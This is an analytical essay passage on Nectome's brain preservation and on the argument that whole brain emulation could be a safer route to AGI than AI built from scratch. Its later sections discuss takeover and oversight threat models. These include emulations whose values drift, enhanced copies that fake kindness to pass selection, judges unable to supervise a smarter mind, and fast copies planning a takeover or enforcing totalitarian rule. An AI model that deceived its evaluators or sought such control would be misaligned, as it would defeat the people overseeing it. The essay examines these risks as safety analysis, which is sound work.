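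Song's recent claims are bolder than the softened slogan. In *Less Dead* (2026), the post that relaunched the company, she wrote that the method preserves all the information needed to revive someone, according to current theories in neuroscience. But neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues were divided over whether anyone could decode memories even from a perfectly preserved brain. Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*, a repost of a 2026 overview, describes a similar survey of more than 300 American physicians. Their median estimate of the chance that preservation, under the right conditions, could retain enough information for revival was 25.5%. The two surveys don't support Linnarsson's certainty or Song's.

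Nectome now has a better answer to MIT's first reason than it had in 2018. *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough*, a company post, argues that Nectome doesn't need to know exactly which molecules matter if it keeps nearly all of them. A single synapse probably contains about two million proteins before preservation, and almost all of them are likely still there afterwards. This doesn't answer MIT's second reason, because keeping more molecules doesn't help anyone tell whether an emulation is conscious.

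### Hastening death

The procedure requires a fresh brain, so customers have to schedule their deaths. Critics feared that the hope of a second life would persuade some people to die sooner than they otherwise would have.

Nectome defends itself by saying it would serve only dying people whom the law allows to choose when they die. In Oregon, where it plans to start, two doctors must agree that the patient has less than six months to live. The patient asks for the drugs, signs a witnessed request, asks again at least 15 days after first asking, and takes the drugs without help. If either doctor thinks the patient is psychologically unwell, a psychiatrist must be involved. A healthy person who wanted to be uploaded could not meet these conditions. The man with early Alzheimer's in Hayworth's story probably could not either, though people like him have some of the strongest reasons to be preserved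 early.

The rules limit how much life a customer is likely to give up, but preservation could still give some patients a reason to die sooner or refuse further treatment. Harms imagines a family choosing preservation over expensive treatment that might bring only a few more years of poor health. He also advises customers to look for pessimistic doctors, because most doctors overestimate how long their patients will live. He may be right about the doctors, but a patient who looks for a short prognosis weakens the safeguard that the defence depends on. Supporters could reply that people already choose assisted death for many reasons, and hope is no worse a reason than the others. That is a fair reply if the hope is realistic, but the evidence for that is disputed.

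### Making the method work after death

Hayworth said in 2018 that if he were terminally ill he would probably choose to die by this method. He also said that Song was walking "a very fine line" by asking people to pay to join a list, and may already have crossed it. He wanted the protocol published in a medical journal first, so that doctors and ethicists could debate it. In his letter supporting the method, he wrote that before it was offered to patients, researchers should test the entire procedure on animals or donated human bodies and publish the results for the medical community to review. In a comment on Harms's article, a scientist at Sparks Brain Preservation, an Oregon organisation with a rival method, wrote that nobody had yet met this standard.

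Nectome spent 2018 to 2025 adapting the procedure to begin after death, because assisted-dying laws don't let a company pump fixative into a living patient. Song first hoped to have two hours, but without oxygen the brain's smallest blood vessels soon narrow and clot, so fixative can no longer reach all the tissue. She concluded that pumping must start within 12 minutes of a quick death, with a blood thinner given beforehand. In 2021 she and two assistants needed 22 minutes to preserve a pig, according to Harms, and they now take around five.

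Song's team described its results in a 2026 preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed when the Lifeboat Foundation summarised it in *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*. When the team started in time, its electron microscope images showed intact membranes and clear synapses, and it could trace the fibres, according to Future Timeline (2026). The team did not recover any brain activity or memories. One reader of *Less Dead* objected that the study covered only five pigs, and that the first two attempts had failed because the tubes were misplaced. The three successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a method that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time.

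Human patients will also be harder to preserve than pigs. Harms noted that the pigs were young and healthy, and as far as he knew they hadn't died from the drugs that Oregon patients drink, which can take hours to kill. He put a 45% probability on complications making full perfusion impossible in at least a quarter of human cases.

Nectome has also changed its storage plan. It would now keep the whole body at about −32 °C instead of cooling it until the tissue turns to glass. At that temperature the cryoprotectant still prevents ice, and storage costs roughly a tenth as much. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, checked part of this himself. According to Song, he watched her preserve a rat five minutes after its heart stopped. She left half the brain in an oven at 60 °C overnight and the other half at −32 °C, and he sent randomly chosen slices to a microscopy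 laboratory. He judged the two halves almost identical, and both traceable.

The oven was meant to speed up any decay. Song and Dever, in *Brain Freeze*, use the rule that chemical reactions run half as fast for every 10 °C drop in temperature. By that rule, 12 hours in the oven corresponds to this much time at −32 °C:

$$12\ \text{hours} \times 2^{(60+32)/10} \approx 7{,}060\ \text{hours} \approx 294\ \text{days}$$

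The rule is crude, and tissue may last much longer than Critch's test could show. But the test covers about ten months, and Song says preserved people are stable for hundreds of years in the cold.

### The offer in 2026

Nectome's standard price is $250,000. Until the end of April 2026 it sold preservations in advance for $100,000. It also sold a $20,000 card that gave 10% off immediately and another 9% for every year the holder waited, so preservation is free after ten years. Buyers can transfer a prepaid preservation or a card to someone else. Harms estimates that each preservation would cost the company about $80,000, including $30,000 for an endowment for storage. He calculates that at full price the company would need about 11 clients a year to break even.

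At the time of Harms's visit, Nectome had not preserved a paying human client. It was looking for a house where clients could die surrounded by their families, and had not yet created the non-profit that would look after the bodies. Its first commercial job was preserving a customer's dog. The 2026 overview that Formosa Deportiva reposted also described the company as not yet providing its service.

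Song expected the Brain Preservation Foundation to certify the method for humans within the year, and has asked Hayworth to be heavily involved. Hayworth is a demanding judge, but Future Timeline also credits him for an image from the preprint. An evaluator who had no part in the research would be more convincing.

### The damage to Nectome's reputation

Nectome lost its MIT partner and much of its standing with neuroscientists in the 2018 dispute. When Harms searched for the company eight years later, the MIT Technology Review article was still the second result. In April 2026 the International Business Times UK retold the story in *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*. Harms blames some of this on Nectome's marketing. He thinks the company should have emphasised saving what it could of people who were already dying, and let customers decide why they wanted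 that.

There is less evidence that the affair cost the company money. Harms reports that the company received about $2 million in early investment and federal grants, and more investment later, including about half a million dollars from the Survival and Flourishing Fund after Critch's test. More recently a group of Chicago investors pulled out, and Jessica Radley, now the chief executive, did not know why. Harms suspects that investors in general currently want to fund only AI companies.

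Neither Harms nor the 2018 coverage mentions a funder rejecting other emulation work because of Nectome. Most of the criticism was about selling a fatal procedure to dying people, which doesn't apply to a grant for mapping a mouse's brain or modelling a fly's. But the public may not make that distinction, and the project MIT gave up was research on mouse brains. A cautious funder could reasonably take that as a warning about partners who sell uploading.

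### Preservation for people worried about AI

Song relaunched the company on LessWrong, where many readers expect AI to transform or destroy the world within decades and so had reason to doubt a plan that might take a century. Nectome's staff replied that even young readers who don't expect to need preservation have parents and grandparents who might. Song predicted that within ten years researchers would produce impressive uploads from brains fixed with aldehydes, and that these would prove the method works. She also disclosed that she had helped to found Eon Systems, whose fruit fly demonstration Carboncopies had disputed, and called that result a "partial upload". One reader worried that the claims about preservation might be exaggerated too.

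Nectome then paid for an essay, *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI*, which considers several possible futures. If AI cures ageing, preservation would save people who die shortly before the cure. If AI kills everyone, preservation would save nobody, and the essay concedes that anyone who can significantly reduce that risk for the same money should do so instead. It also argues that preservation could make AI development less hurried, because some people want superintelligent AI as soon as possible as the only way they see to save themselves or others from death, and preservation would give them a reason to wait.

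That argument works only if fear of death is an important motive for the people who set the pace of AI development, and if they trust brain preservation. Sam Altman put down a deposit with Nectome in 2018 and still went on to run one of the leading AI companies. He is only one person, and a refundable deposit shows little commitment, but his example doesn't support the argument.

Another reader raised the opposite fear, that a hostile AI or government might revive preserved people in order to torture them. Nectome offers to cremate clients under conditions they specify, which Song thinks reduces the danger to roughly what living people face. This safeguard works only if someone still controls the bodies and recognises the danger in time.

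## The argument that emulation would be a safer route to advanced AI

Someone who hopes to wake up as an emulation can wait in cold storage for a century. People who want emulation to protect humanity from AI need it much sooner. They fear that companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, before anyone knows how to give it goals that people could live with. They propose copying a mind that already has acceptable goals. The argument has six premises:

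1. Advanced AI built from scratch may not share human values.
2. An emulation of a decent person would share them.
3. Emulations could do useful work, or engineers could improve them, without losing those values.
4. Emulations could arrive in time to matter.
5. Money spent now would make them arrive sooner.
6. Hurrying them along wouldn't create worse risks than it removed.

The argument needs all six premises to be true. If AGI arrived in 2035 and the first human emulation in 2060, emulated people might come too late to help, even if they had excellent values. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. The premises about timing and money rest on forecasts, which grantmakers have to weigh against other uses of the same money. The premise about worse risks depends largely on whether partial emulations would speed up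 other AI. The premises about values would matter even if emulation were only a few years away.

### Emulation before AGI

The argument is a case of *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones to change the order in which they arrive. For example, a health agency might fund a vaccine against a virus while discouraging laboratories from making the virus more contagious. Scientists might eventually manage both, but people would be much safer if the vaccine came first. A funder can accept this reasoning without believing that anyone can prevent AGI. The Foresight Institute applied the idea to emulation in its announcement *foresight neurotech workshop 2023* (2023), hoping that software minds with human values might exist by the time AGI arrived. It added three conditions: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort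 must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and the effort must not bring other risks or ethical problems.

The idea was popular among people worried about AI before anyone had examined it closely. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the Singularity Summit 2009, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. The participants had chosen to attend, so their answers are a poor guide to what neuroscientists or AI researchers thought.

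In 2010 a LessWrong contributor argued that emulation would be safer by comparing two scenarios. In one, scientists build an AI that they believe is safe, examine it as well as they can, and connect it to the internet. In the other, they upload a thousand of their best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. The contributor thought the second world could survive more mistakes, because if a few of the uploaded people turned out to be sociopaths, the rest could stop them. The contributor also thought the public would understand the danger of a ruthless person more easily than that of a badly designed AI. Some readers replied that power corrupts people. Another pointed out that more researchers already worked on emulation than on making AI safe, so an extra dollar would do more good if spent on AI safety.

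Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) examined how emulated workers would behave once employers could copy them like software. He expected competition to favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion for the good of the group. He thought such groups might solve problems of global cooperation that people can't, but might also override human values.

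In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a 2011 talk at the AGI-11 conference on her joint work with Shulman, Salamon described four conditions in which the world might settle permanently: totalitarianism, human extinction, an AI that rapidly improves itself under control, and one that does so out of control (video, slides and transcript in MIRI 2014). She argued that neither the present nor a world with emulations could last, so the useful question was whether passing through emulation would improve the odds of a good permanent outcome. She thought it probably would, but she was much less sure that anyone could make emulation come first, because better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience also help people build brain-like AI.

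A two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit was more discouraging. The group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate technology related to emulation, though it admitted many shortcomings in how it had collected opinions. The tiebreaker was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, which the group thought was worse. Readers quoted this conclusion in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, a LessWrong discussion of the workshop's report. When one asked whether the same reasoning applied to AI built from scratch, another replied that it did, and that the institute had already recommended against speeding that up.

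Some simple arithmetic shows how people could prefer a world with emulations first and still oppose hurrying them. Let $q$ be the chance that emulation comes before AGI, $P_E$ the chance of a good outcome if it does, and $P_A$ the chance if it doesn't:

$$P(\text{good}) = q\,P_E + (1-q)\,P_A$$

The workshop put $P_A$ at roughly 14%. With made-up figures of 30% for $P_E$ and 5% for $q$, the total is 14.8%. Research that raised $q$ to 6% would raise the total to about 15.0%. But if it also brought AGI closer, and the shorter time to prepare cut $P_A$ to 13%, the total would fall to about 14.0%. Speeding up emulation could therefore be a mistake even if emulation were more than twice as safe as AGI built from scratch.

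By 2014 the discussion had moved on to the dangers of emulation itself. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which researchers solve the preceding problems. Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* the same year, had worked with Vincent Müller to survey several groups about which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose more than one. Among participants at AGI conferences, 46% included whole brain emulation, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. None of the respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI did.

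### Three uses for an emulated person

People who make the safety argument have variously imagined using emulations as trusted labour, enhancing one until it is superhuman, or studying one as a working example of human values.

| Use | How long the copy must stay faithful | Number of copies | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labour | Hours, if supervisors keep restarting it; months or years if it has to learn | Thousands, unless each runs very fast | Human speed for work that many copies can share, far higher for work they can't |
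| Enhanced mind | Through every change to its brain | Many for testing, then a few | Human speed at first |
| Specimen of values | As long as the change of mind under study takes | One for each person studied, from many backgrounds | Fast enough to give results before people settle the goals of AI |

Shulman described how an employer could get more work out of copies. People work much better when they are rested and interested, so the employer would save an emulation in that state. For each short task, the employer would start a copy from the saved state, delete it when it finished and give the processors to the next copy. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For AI safety, the tasks might include watching less humanlike AI systems, which Salamon thought fast copies could do more easily than people could.

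Salamon also hoped that fast emulations would give researchers more time to make AI safe. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project with a similar lead had emulations that ran 1,000 times faster than people, its researchers would have 4,000 years of thinking time. She made this conditional on plentiful hardware, but the hardware would also have to be fast enough. A model that updates its neurons once per millisecond of brain time must finish each update in a microsecond to run 1,000 times faster than a person. Processors in a large cluster take roughly that long just to exchange a message, and they have to exchange messages constantly because neurons on one processor connect to neurons on others. Feng's simulation of a human brain ran far slower than real time. Purpose-built machines might do much better, but a thousandfold speed-up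 is a strong assumption about hardware that nobody has designed.

Running 1,000 copies at human speed avoids the problem but wouldn't speed up every kind of work equally. The copies could check 1,000 pieces of computer code in the time one person checks one, but they couldn't necessarily finish a long chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, in a thousandth of the time.

Studying an emulation is less demanding because nobody has to give it any power. Researchers could start an emulated woman twice from the same saved state and give her the same moral dilemma with one fact changed the second time. An interviewer can't do this with a living person, who remembers the first conversation. Repeating the experiment with different facts might show which ones affect her judgement, which could help researchers decide what an AI should learn from her.

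It isn't clear how much researchers need emulations to learn about human values. They can already interview and observe living people, and large language models have learned a great deal about those values from human writing. One person's values may also be unusual, and studying each additional person would require another destructive scan. An emulation would be most useful for predicting how someone's values would change after years of reflection, but those predictions would also be the hardest to check, because there would be no record of how the original person would have changed.

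Restarting and retesting emulations to make them predictable may mean experimenting on people. Shulman set aside the question of whether emulations have mental states, since they could replace human workers either way. Salamon thought moral objections might prevent operators from using these methods. Such objections could undermine the safety argument, because the methods that would make emulations most trustworthy are the ones people would least accept if emulations could suffer.

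### AI values and human values

Salamon argued for the first premise by noting that intelligent beings rearrange the world to suit their goals, and that more intelligent ones can rearrange it more thoroughly. Most very large changes would kill people. Values already differ starkly between animal species, and the range of values a machine could have seems much larger, so she compared designing a powerful AI that would keep people's arrangements in place to threading a needle.

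The argument was easier to accept in 2011, when nobody knew what advanced AI would be like. Language models can now discuss ethics fluently, but a system can know what people value without acting on it, as a con artist does, so the premise still stands as a warning. Engineers can also examine the internal workings of a language model, train it and test it in ways that no one has yet tried on an emulated brain. Anyone relying on premises about values must now show that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI that developers had worked hard to make safe.

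### A slightly wrong copy

Salamon trusted emulations mainly because they are relatively familiar. Psychologists already study how people behave, so an emulation project could choose its candidates and design rules for them years before it scanned anyone, whereas nobody can screen an AI that has yet to be invented. Some supporters added that a sloppy emulation would probably not work at all, and one that worked would have motives fairly close to the original person's. A sloppy AI design, by contrast, may perform very well while having terrible goals, which tempts developers to trade safety for speed.

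The second of these points depends on which part of the emulation is wrong. The brain's moment-to-moment processing seems fairly robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue through injury or surgery can often still think and speak. The update rules for learning and memory look more delicate. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, impair the formation of new memories, and a common class of antidepressants changes how people process emotion. Lack of sleep disrupts the protein synthesis that helps fix memories in place. Someone in any of these states can hold a sensible conversation, and an emulation with slightly wrong update rules probably could too.

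Imagine a project that emulates a careful, kind engineer to look for faults in AI systems. On the first day she jokes with her colleagues, recalls her childhood and passes every test. But her model strengthens frightening memories a little too much each night, by 1%. If nothing corrected the error, after 90 nights those memories would be about 2.4 times as strong as they should be:

$$1.01^{90} \approx 2.4$$

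An emulated engineer with a faulty update rule might come to believe that her colleagues were hiding things from her, and act on it. Real brains have mechanisms that limit such changes, and a good model would include them, but those mechanisms are also update rules that modellers could get wrong. The emulation may even be worse off than a drugged or sleep-deprived person. A tired person recovers after sleep, and colleagues know what tiredness looks like, but the engineer's fault would persist and might push her into states that no biological brain can reach.

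Shulman proposed dealing with changing values by limiting how long each copy runs. After a short period of work, operators would replace the copy with a fresh one from the same saved state, so the engineer would never have 90 nights in which to drift. This would work well for reviewing a page of code, for which a model with fixed synapses might be enough, but badly for research, because she would forget each day's discoveries. Shulman suggested letting a copy learn what a longer project required and then saving a new state, but that state would include any drift that happened during the learning, so operators would have to keep testing the copy's judgement.

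The method also requires her to accept deletion. Shulman pointed out that some people hold views that would allow it. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. A project could choose candidates with such attitudes, but people willing to be deleted thousands of times may not represent ordinary human values well.

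Modellers might also fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, training the unknown parts of the model until the emulation performed well on tests. This could be a mistake, because it's much easier to find learning rules that work than to find the ones the emulated person's brain used. The emulation might resemble that person for half a minute, then behave less and less like them as the artificial rules had more effect. The project would then have built a new kind of AI with some human parts, and the original reason for trusting it would no longer apply.

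### Changing the mind to make it smarter

The same problem is harder with an enhanced emulation, because engineers would be changing its brain on purpose. Shulman described how they might make thousands or millions of copies, give them different training or alter the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes, and use the best performers as the template for the next round. He expected most software changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. Salamon warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

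Selecting emulations for performance can favor ones that no longer share the original person's values. Suppose a change makes the engineer better at mathematics by making her less interested in other people. She would score higher, and the project would copy her. Adding a test of kindness would help only if she didn't know how to fake kindness, which becomes harder to ensure as she becomes more intelligent.

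A cautious project could keep unaltered copies of the engineer as judges. They would interview each new version and reject any whose values they found disturbing, and the project could always go back to an earlier saved state. It should compare every version with the original, because small changes between versions could add up to a large one. These safeguards are better than any available for changing a living person's brain. But the judges would eventually have to assess someone much more intelligent than themselves, who might have good reasons for a strange conclusion or might only be persuasive. They would then face nearly the same problem as people trying to supervise a superhuman AI.

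Salamon also noted that the brain resembles spaghetti code, a term for a program so tangled that changing one part affects many others. This makes the brain hard to enhance, but it may also make emulations safer than AI, since an emulation would struggle to improve itself quickly, giving people more time to notice if something was wrong.

### The power of a fast, copyable person

Even a perfect copy of a decent person might not stay decent in the job that safety advocates have in mind. She would have lost her body, could meet copies of herself, and might have more power than anyone has ever had. Many people with severe paralysis adapt without losing their character, which is some evidence that she could cope with the loss of her body, but the evidence about how people handle power is much less reassuring.

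The 2010 proposal to upload a thousand different people was a partial answer. Suppose that each candidate, even after careful screening, has a 10% chance of abusing power, and that a panel of three must agree before anyone can use the system. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are untrustworthy is

$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

or one in a thousand. If they are three copies of one person, it is still about one in ten, because a fault in her character would be in all of them. Different people would face the same temptations, so their faults wouldn't be fully independent either, but a mixed group is clearly safer than a clan of copies.

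Shulman argued that the ability to copy emulations would be more useful to a single ruler than to a committee. A government could fill its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of one loyal person, replace each copy before its loyalty wavered, and assign a copy to watch each resident. It could use them to ban weapons of mass destruction and protect a liberal constitution, or to maintain a permanent totalitarian state. A revolution usually needs some soldiers to change sides, and perhaps none of these copies would.

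He also proposed that rival countries could use copies to keep the peace, for example by checking that both sides obeyed a ban on a dangerous technology. Each country would contribute copies of its own trusted people to a joint inspection team. The team would run inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering, and all of them would see the same evidence. Any member could alert the outside world to a violation, but only in short, public messages, to prevent anyone from smuggling out secrets in code. Afterwards the operators would return the inspectors to their saved states, so they would remember nothing they had seen. This would let each country open its most sensitive sites without giving away military secrets.

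The proposal depends on keeping computers secure, because a thief who stole the inspectors' files could interrogate copies of them until one talked. Eckersley and Sandberg treated computer security as the central question about emulation generally. They concluded that emulation appears comparatively safe if owners can in practice enforce their rights to computing time, but would probably destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. They also argued that open research and free software would make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, and possibly more dangerous if they can't. They pointed to some arguments that secure computers are achievable, and tentatively recommended open research.

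They also thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They made a weaker argument that it would perhaps be safer if researchers scanned brains before fully understanding them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Their preference for slow computers conflicts with Salamon's hope of turning a four-year lead into thousands of years. Fast hardware would give a responsible project time to think, but it would also give an irresponsible one time to plan a takeover, and the outside world would have only weeks to respond to either.

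### Competition among copies

Competition could change emulations' values without anyone intending it. Shulman's argument draws on Hanson's work on the economics of copied workers. If an emulated accountant can earn $50 an hour and the computer she runs on rents for $5 an hour, people will keep copying her until wages fall and rents rise so far that she earns only enough to pay for her own computer. In Hanson's models, the economy might double every few weeks or less, while wages for most jobs fall below what a biological person needs to live.

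When all emulations earn just enough to keep running, a group that does 10% more work on the same hardware can outbid the others for computers, and those who fall behind can no longer afford to run. A change that raised output but carried a small risk of insanity, or slightly weakened affection for other people, would therefore spread, because those who refused it would disappear. Bostrom warned in 2004 that competition of this kind could eventually eliminate happiness, humour and conscious experience. The decency of the first emulations wouldn't help much, because their descendants would give it up to compete.

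Governments could ban risky changes to minds, but a country that did so might fall behind one that didn't, and very quickly in an economy that doubles every few weeks. Shulman gave an example of what might follow. Two powers each have weapons that would completely destroy the other, but a retaliatory strike would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Attacking would be a disaster to people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could regard losing 90% of its members as no worse than the deletions it carries out every day, and replace them afterwards.

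Shulman's suggested remedy was to put the right people in charge early. If developers carefully chose, tested and educated the first emulations, benevolent groups of copies might cooperate to form a *singleton*, a single decision-making authority able to stop the competition. Regularly deleting and restarting copies would protect their values from drift in the meantime. Shulman recognised that this makes it easier to form any singleton, including one with objectionable values. His remedy trades the danger of unrestrained competition for a higher risk of permanent rule by the wrong group, so it depends on the first project to succeed being careful and well-meaning.

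### The second transition

A world that handled emulation well would still have to deal with AGI. Salamon made this point herself: if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. People who develop AGI directly go through one dangerous transition, and people who develop emulations first go through two. If $s$ is the chance of getting through the emulation stage safely and $a$ is the chance that the later AGI is safe, then

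$$P_E = s \times a$$

If the emulation stage carries a 30% chance of disaster, $s$ is 0.7, and $a$ would have to be more than 20% to beat the workshop's 14% estimate for AI that comes first. Emulations would therefore have to make AGI substantially safer just to offset the danger they add.

Salamon gave several reasons to expect that they would. An emulated society might coordinate better and take longer views, since its members could live indefinitely and would have lived through radical technological change. Computers would also improve more slowly from their point of view. She mentioned a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, that every 18 months the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. For researchers running 100 times faster than people, each 18-month improvement in hardware would take 150 years of their time, giving them far longer to understand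 each generation of AI before the next. If they sped up with every new generation of computers, the interval would grow even longer.

In the LessWrong discussion of the workshop, one participant objected that emulation would speed up the work of researchers who wanted to build AGI quickly as much as the work of those who wanted to make it safe. The balance between them wouldn't change unless the safety-minded group controlled most of the emulations, and getting that control might be no easier than solving the safety problem beforehand with ordinary researchers.

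Another participant thought that a race to build emulations would at least be fairer than a race to build AI. Safe AI is probably much harder to build than unsafe AI, so without emulation, safety-minded developers would need a large advantage to finish first. With emulation, both sides would be building the same thing, and the safety-minded side might need only a narrow lead. Even a winner with no particular interest in safety would already have most of the power that AGI could give it, so it would have little reason to rush into AGI and could take its time to think.

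The first participant replied that stupidity might be reason enough. He suggested developing enough of the theory of safe AI before emulations exist to make a deliberate delay respectable, so that whoever won the race would have a good argument for waiting.

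## The objection that partial emulations would speed up other AI

Salamon, Shulman and the LessWrong participants mostly argued about a world with a finished emulation. Any real project would spend most of its time working toward one, and would produce models of neurons, circuits and learning rules along the way. Critics fear that AI companies would use these models to build dangerous AI long before anyone had a trustworthy emulated person.

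A *partial brain emulation* is a model or method that captures some of what makes brains intelligent without reproducing a whole person. A very accurate simulation of one neuron over several days, including how its synapses change as it learns, would count. *Neuromorphic AI* is AI that borrows algorithms from the brain without copying any particular person. A company could make neuromorphic AI by building the simulated neuron's learning rule into billions of artificial units and training them on text from the internet. The resulting AI might learn as efficiently as a person and still have no human motives.

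A connectome maps the connections between neurons. The fly connectome became a model only when Shiu and his colleagues added a rule for how each neuron responds. People who accept the rest of the objection still disagree about whether publishing a connectome would make partial emulations much easier to build.

Bostrom gave an early version of this objection in *Superintelligence*. He called two technologies coupled if work on one tends to bring about the other. He thought emulation might be coupled to neuromorphic AI, because researchers could learn enough about the brain to imitate some of its algorithms before they could copy all of it. He also thought neuromorphic AI might be less safe than AI designed from first principles, since its makers might only partly understand the algorithms they copied. Pushing for emulation might therefore lead to a more dangerous kind of AI than the one it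 was meant to prevent.

### Benson-Tilsen's argument

Bostrom treated this as a risk to weigh against the benefits. In a 2026 essay, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote a well-known MIRI paper on reasoning under uncertainty, argued that we should expect it to happen. He thinks a finished human emulation would probably be worth its own dangers, and objects only to the research leading to it. He cautions that he is far from an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.

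His first premise is that research will pass through many partial results. A brain has common and rare cell types, regions near the surface and deep inside, and processes that take from a millisecond to several weeks, so researchers will master the easy parts years before the hard ones. It would be unusual for a scanner to yield nothing during 95% of its development and then deliver a complete brain. Work on the fly supports him so far, since researchers have mapped its full wiring but have no good account of how its synapses change.

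The second premise is that AI developers will use whatever is useful, since their job is to turn pieces of intelligent behaviour into products and they have the computers and staff to do it. Benson-Tilsen cites AI safety research as a precedent. In his view, researchers who published ideas about how advanced AI might work, hoping to make it safe, did not make it safe but did help others build more capable systems. When a reader proposed starting with flies, mice and small primates, because an emulated mouse would be very unlikely to take over the world, he replied that someone else could take the mouse's cortex, enlarge it enormously and train it with ordinary machine learning.

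The same reader thought the leak hardly mattered, because AI companies have no trouble improving their systems without help from neuroscientists. Benson-Tilsen's answer is probably the best point in the exchange. Anyone who hopes an emulated person will rescue humanity must believe that this person could do something important that the companies' AI can't. But then the project must get that ability into a computer, and it will very likely do so before the copy is complete and trustworthy. Someone who thinks human brains have no such advantage avoids this problem but gives up much of the reason for wanting emulations.

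His third premise is that a useful partial emulation is a long way from a faithful one. A copy that lacks one of the features that make people humane could still be very capable. It is far easier to train a model to be more useful than to be more human, so a project that runs out of money or ideas will probably have produced something powerful but only partly human. Benson-Tilsen concedes that his examples of missing features were fanciful and that real cases of people with unusual brains would have made the point better.

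He concludes that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm, and that the value of the work turns positive only near the end. A funder deciding whether to start also has to ask how much harm, and how likely success is. Let $p$ be the chance that a programme produces a faithful emulation in time to help, $B$ the reduction in existential risk if it does, and $H$ the expected increase in risk from partial results that others use along the way:

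$$\text{value} = pB - H$$

Suppose that $p$ is 2% and $B$ is 10 percentage points, so that $pB$ is 0.2 points. If the programme has a 50% chance of leaking something that adds 1 point of risk, $H$ is 0.5 and the programme does more harm than good. If the leak adds only 0.1 points, $H$ is 0.05 and the programme is worth having. These numbers are invented, but someone could accept all three premises and still favour the research if the leaks added little enough risk.

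### Four ways around it

A project could try to keep its partial results secret until it had a complete emulation. Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone could keep such a large project secret for the many years it would need. So few people work on emulation that a secret programme would have to hire a large share of them and stop them from publishing. Some would leave and take what they knew with them. Even the news that a method worked would help competitors, because they would know which approach to try. He thinks secrecy would be more practical for a short project, which might be possible if other groups had already worked out the brain's main algorithms but hadn't yet built a dangerous AI with them. A secret project could then work quickly to add the human wiring, and a leak would reveal less new and dangerous information.

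A second option is to copy the brain without understanding it. With a scanner that recorded every atom, a project could simulate the atoms, learn nothing about how thought works, and shut down without publishing if the simulation failed. Benson-Tilsen calls this coherent but impractical, though he admits he gives little argument that it is impractical. He points out that people who think emulation is feasible usually rely on a shortcut, such as modelling one neuron or one small column of cortex very well and then repeating the model across the brain. An AI company would want a component that works everywhere in the cortex. The equipment is also a problem, because it could be used to copy only part of a brain.

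A project might instead leave out the update rules, on the theory that the dangerous algorithms are the ones that govern learning. The emulated person would then behave normally for perhaps 30 seconds, and Benson-Tilsen thinks such a copy would be about as useful as a large language model, which companies already have. One reader suggested chaining many short-lived copies, each solving a small piece of a problem and passing on its answer, much as Shulman had imagined for short tasks. Benson-Tilsen asked whether any arrangement of 30-second people could save the world within five years, and what they would add to modern AI.

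The remaining option is to fill the gaps with machine learning. Some evidence suggests that Zanichelli and colleagues' plan to infer function from structure can work without much training on behaviour. Holler and colleagues (2021) recorded from connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. But strength is only one electrical property, and knowing it is little help in predicting how the synapse will change over the next day. Benson-Tilsen expects projects to fill in the rest by training the model until it performs well, as Lappalainen and colleagues did when they trained their fly network to detect motion. He says he may be reading too much into the proposal.

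Such training would weaken the claim that the finished copy is human. Benson-Tilsen adds that the project would show AI companies how to combine parts of a brain with their own methods, and that the companies could continue that work with no interest in the human part.

### Byrnes's case for connectomics

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, has thought about this for years and agrees with much of it. In *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, an earlier talk for the Foresight Institute's podcast, he predicted that researchers would soon develop brain-like algorithms and discussed how to make the results desirable. He weakly expects most projects that call themselves emulation research to do harm, but he objects to judging them all by one general argument, because some kinds of brain data would do much more to make AI safe than to make it capable.

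His reasoning depends on dividing the brain into two parts. He thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, and the danger is that someone could understand it well enough to run something similar on a computer. The other part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, contains the circuits for innate drives such as hunger, fear and the need for company. It consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons, many of them in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. Each group has its own job, and one might track loneliness.

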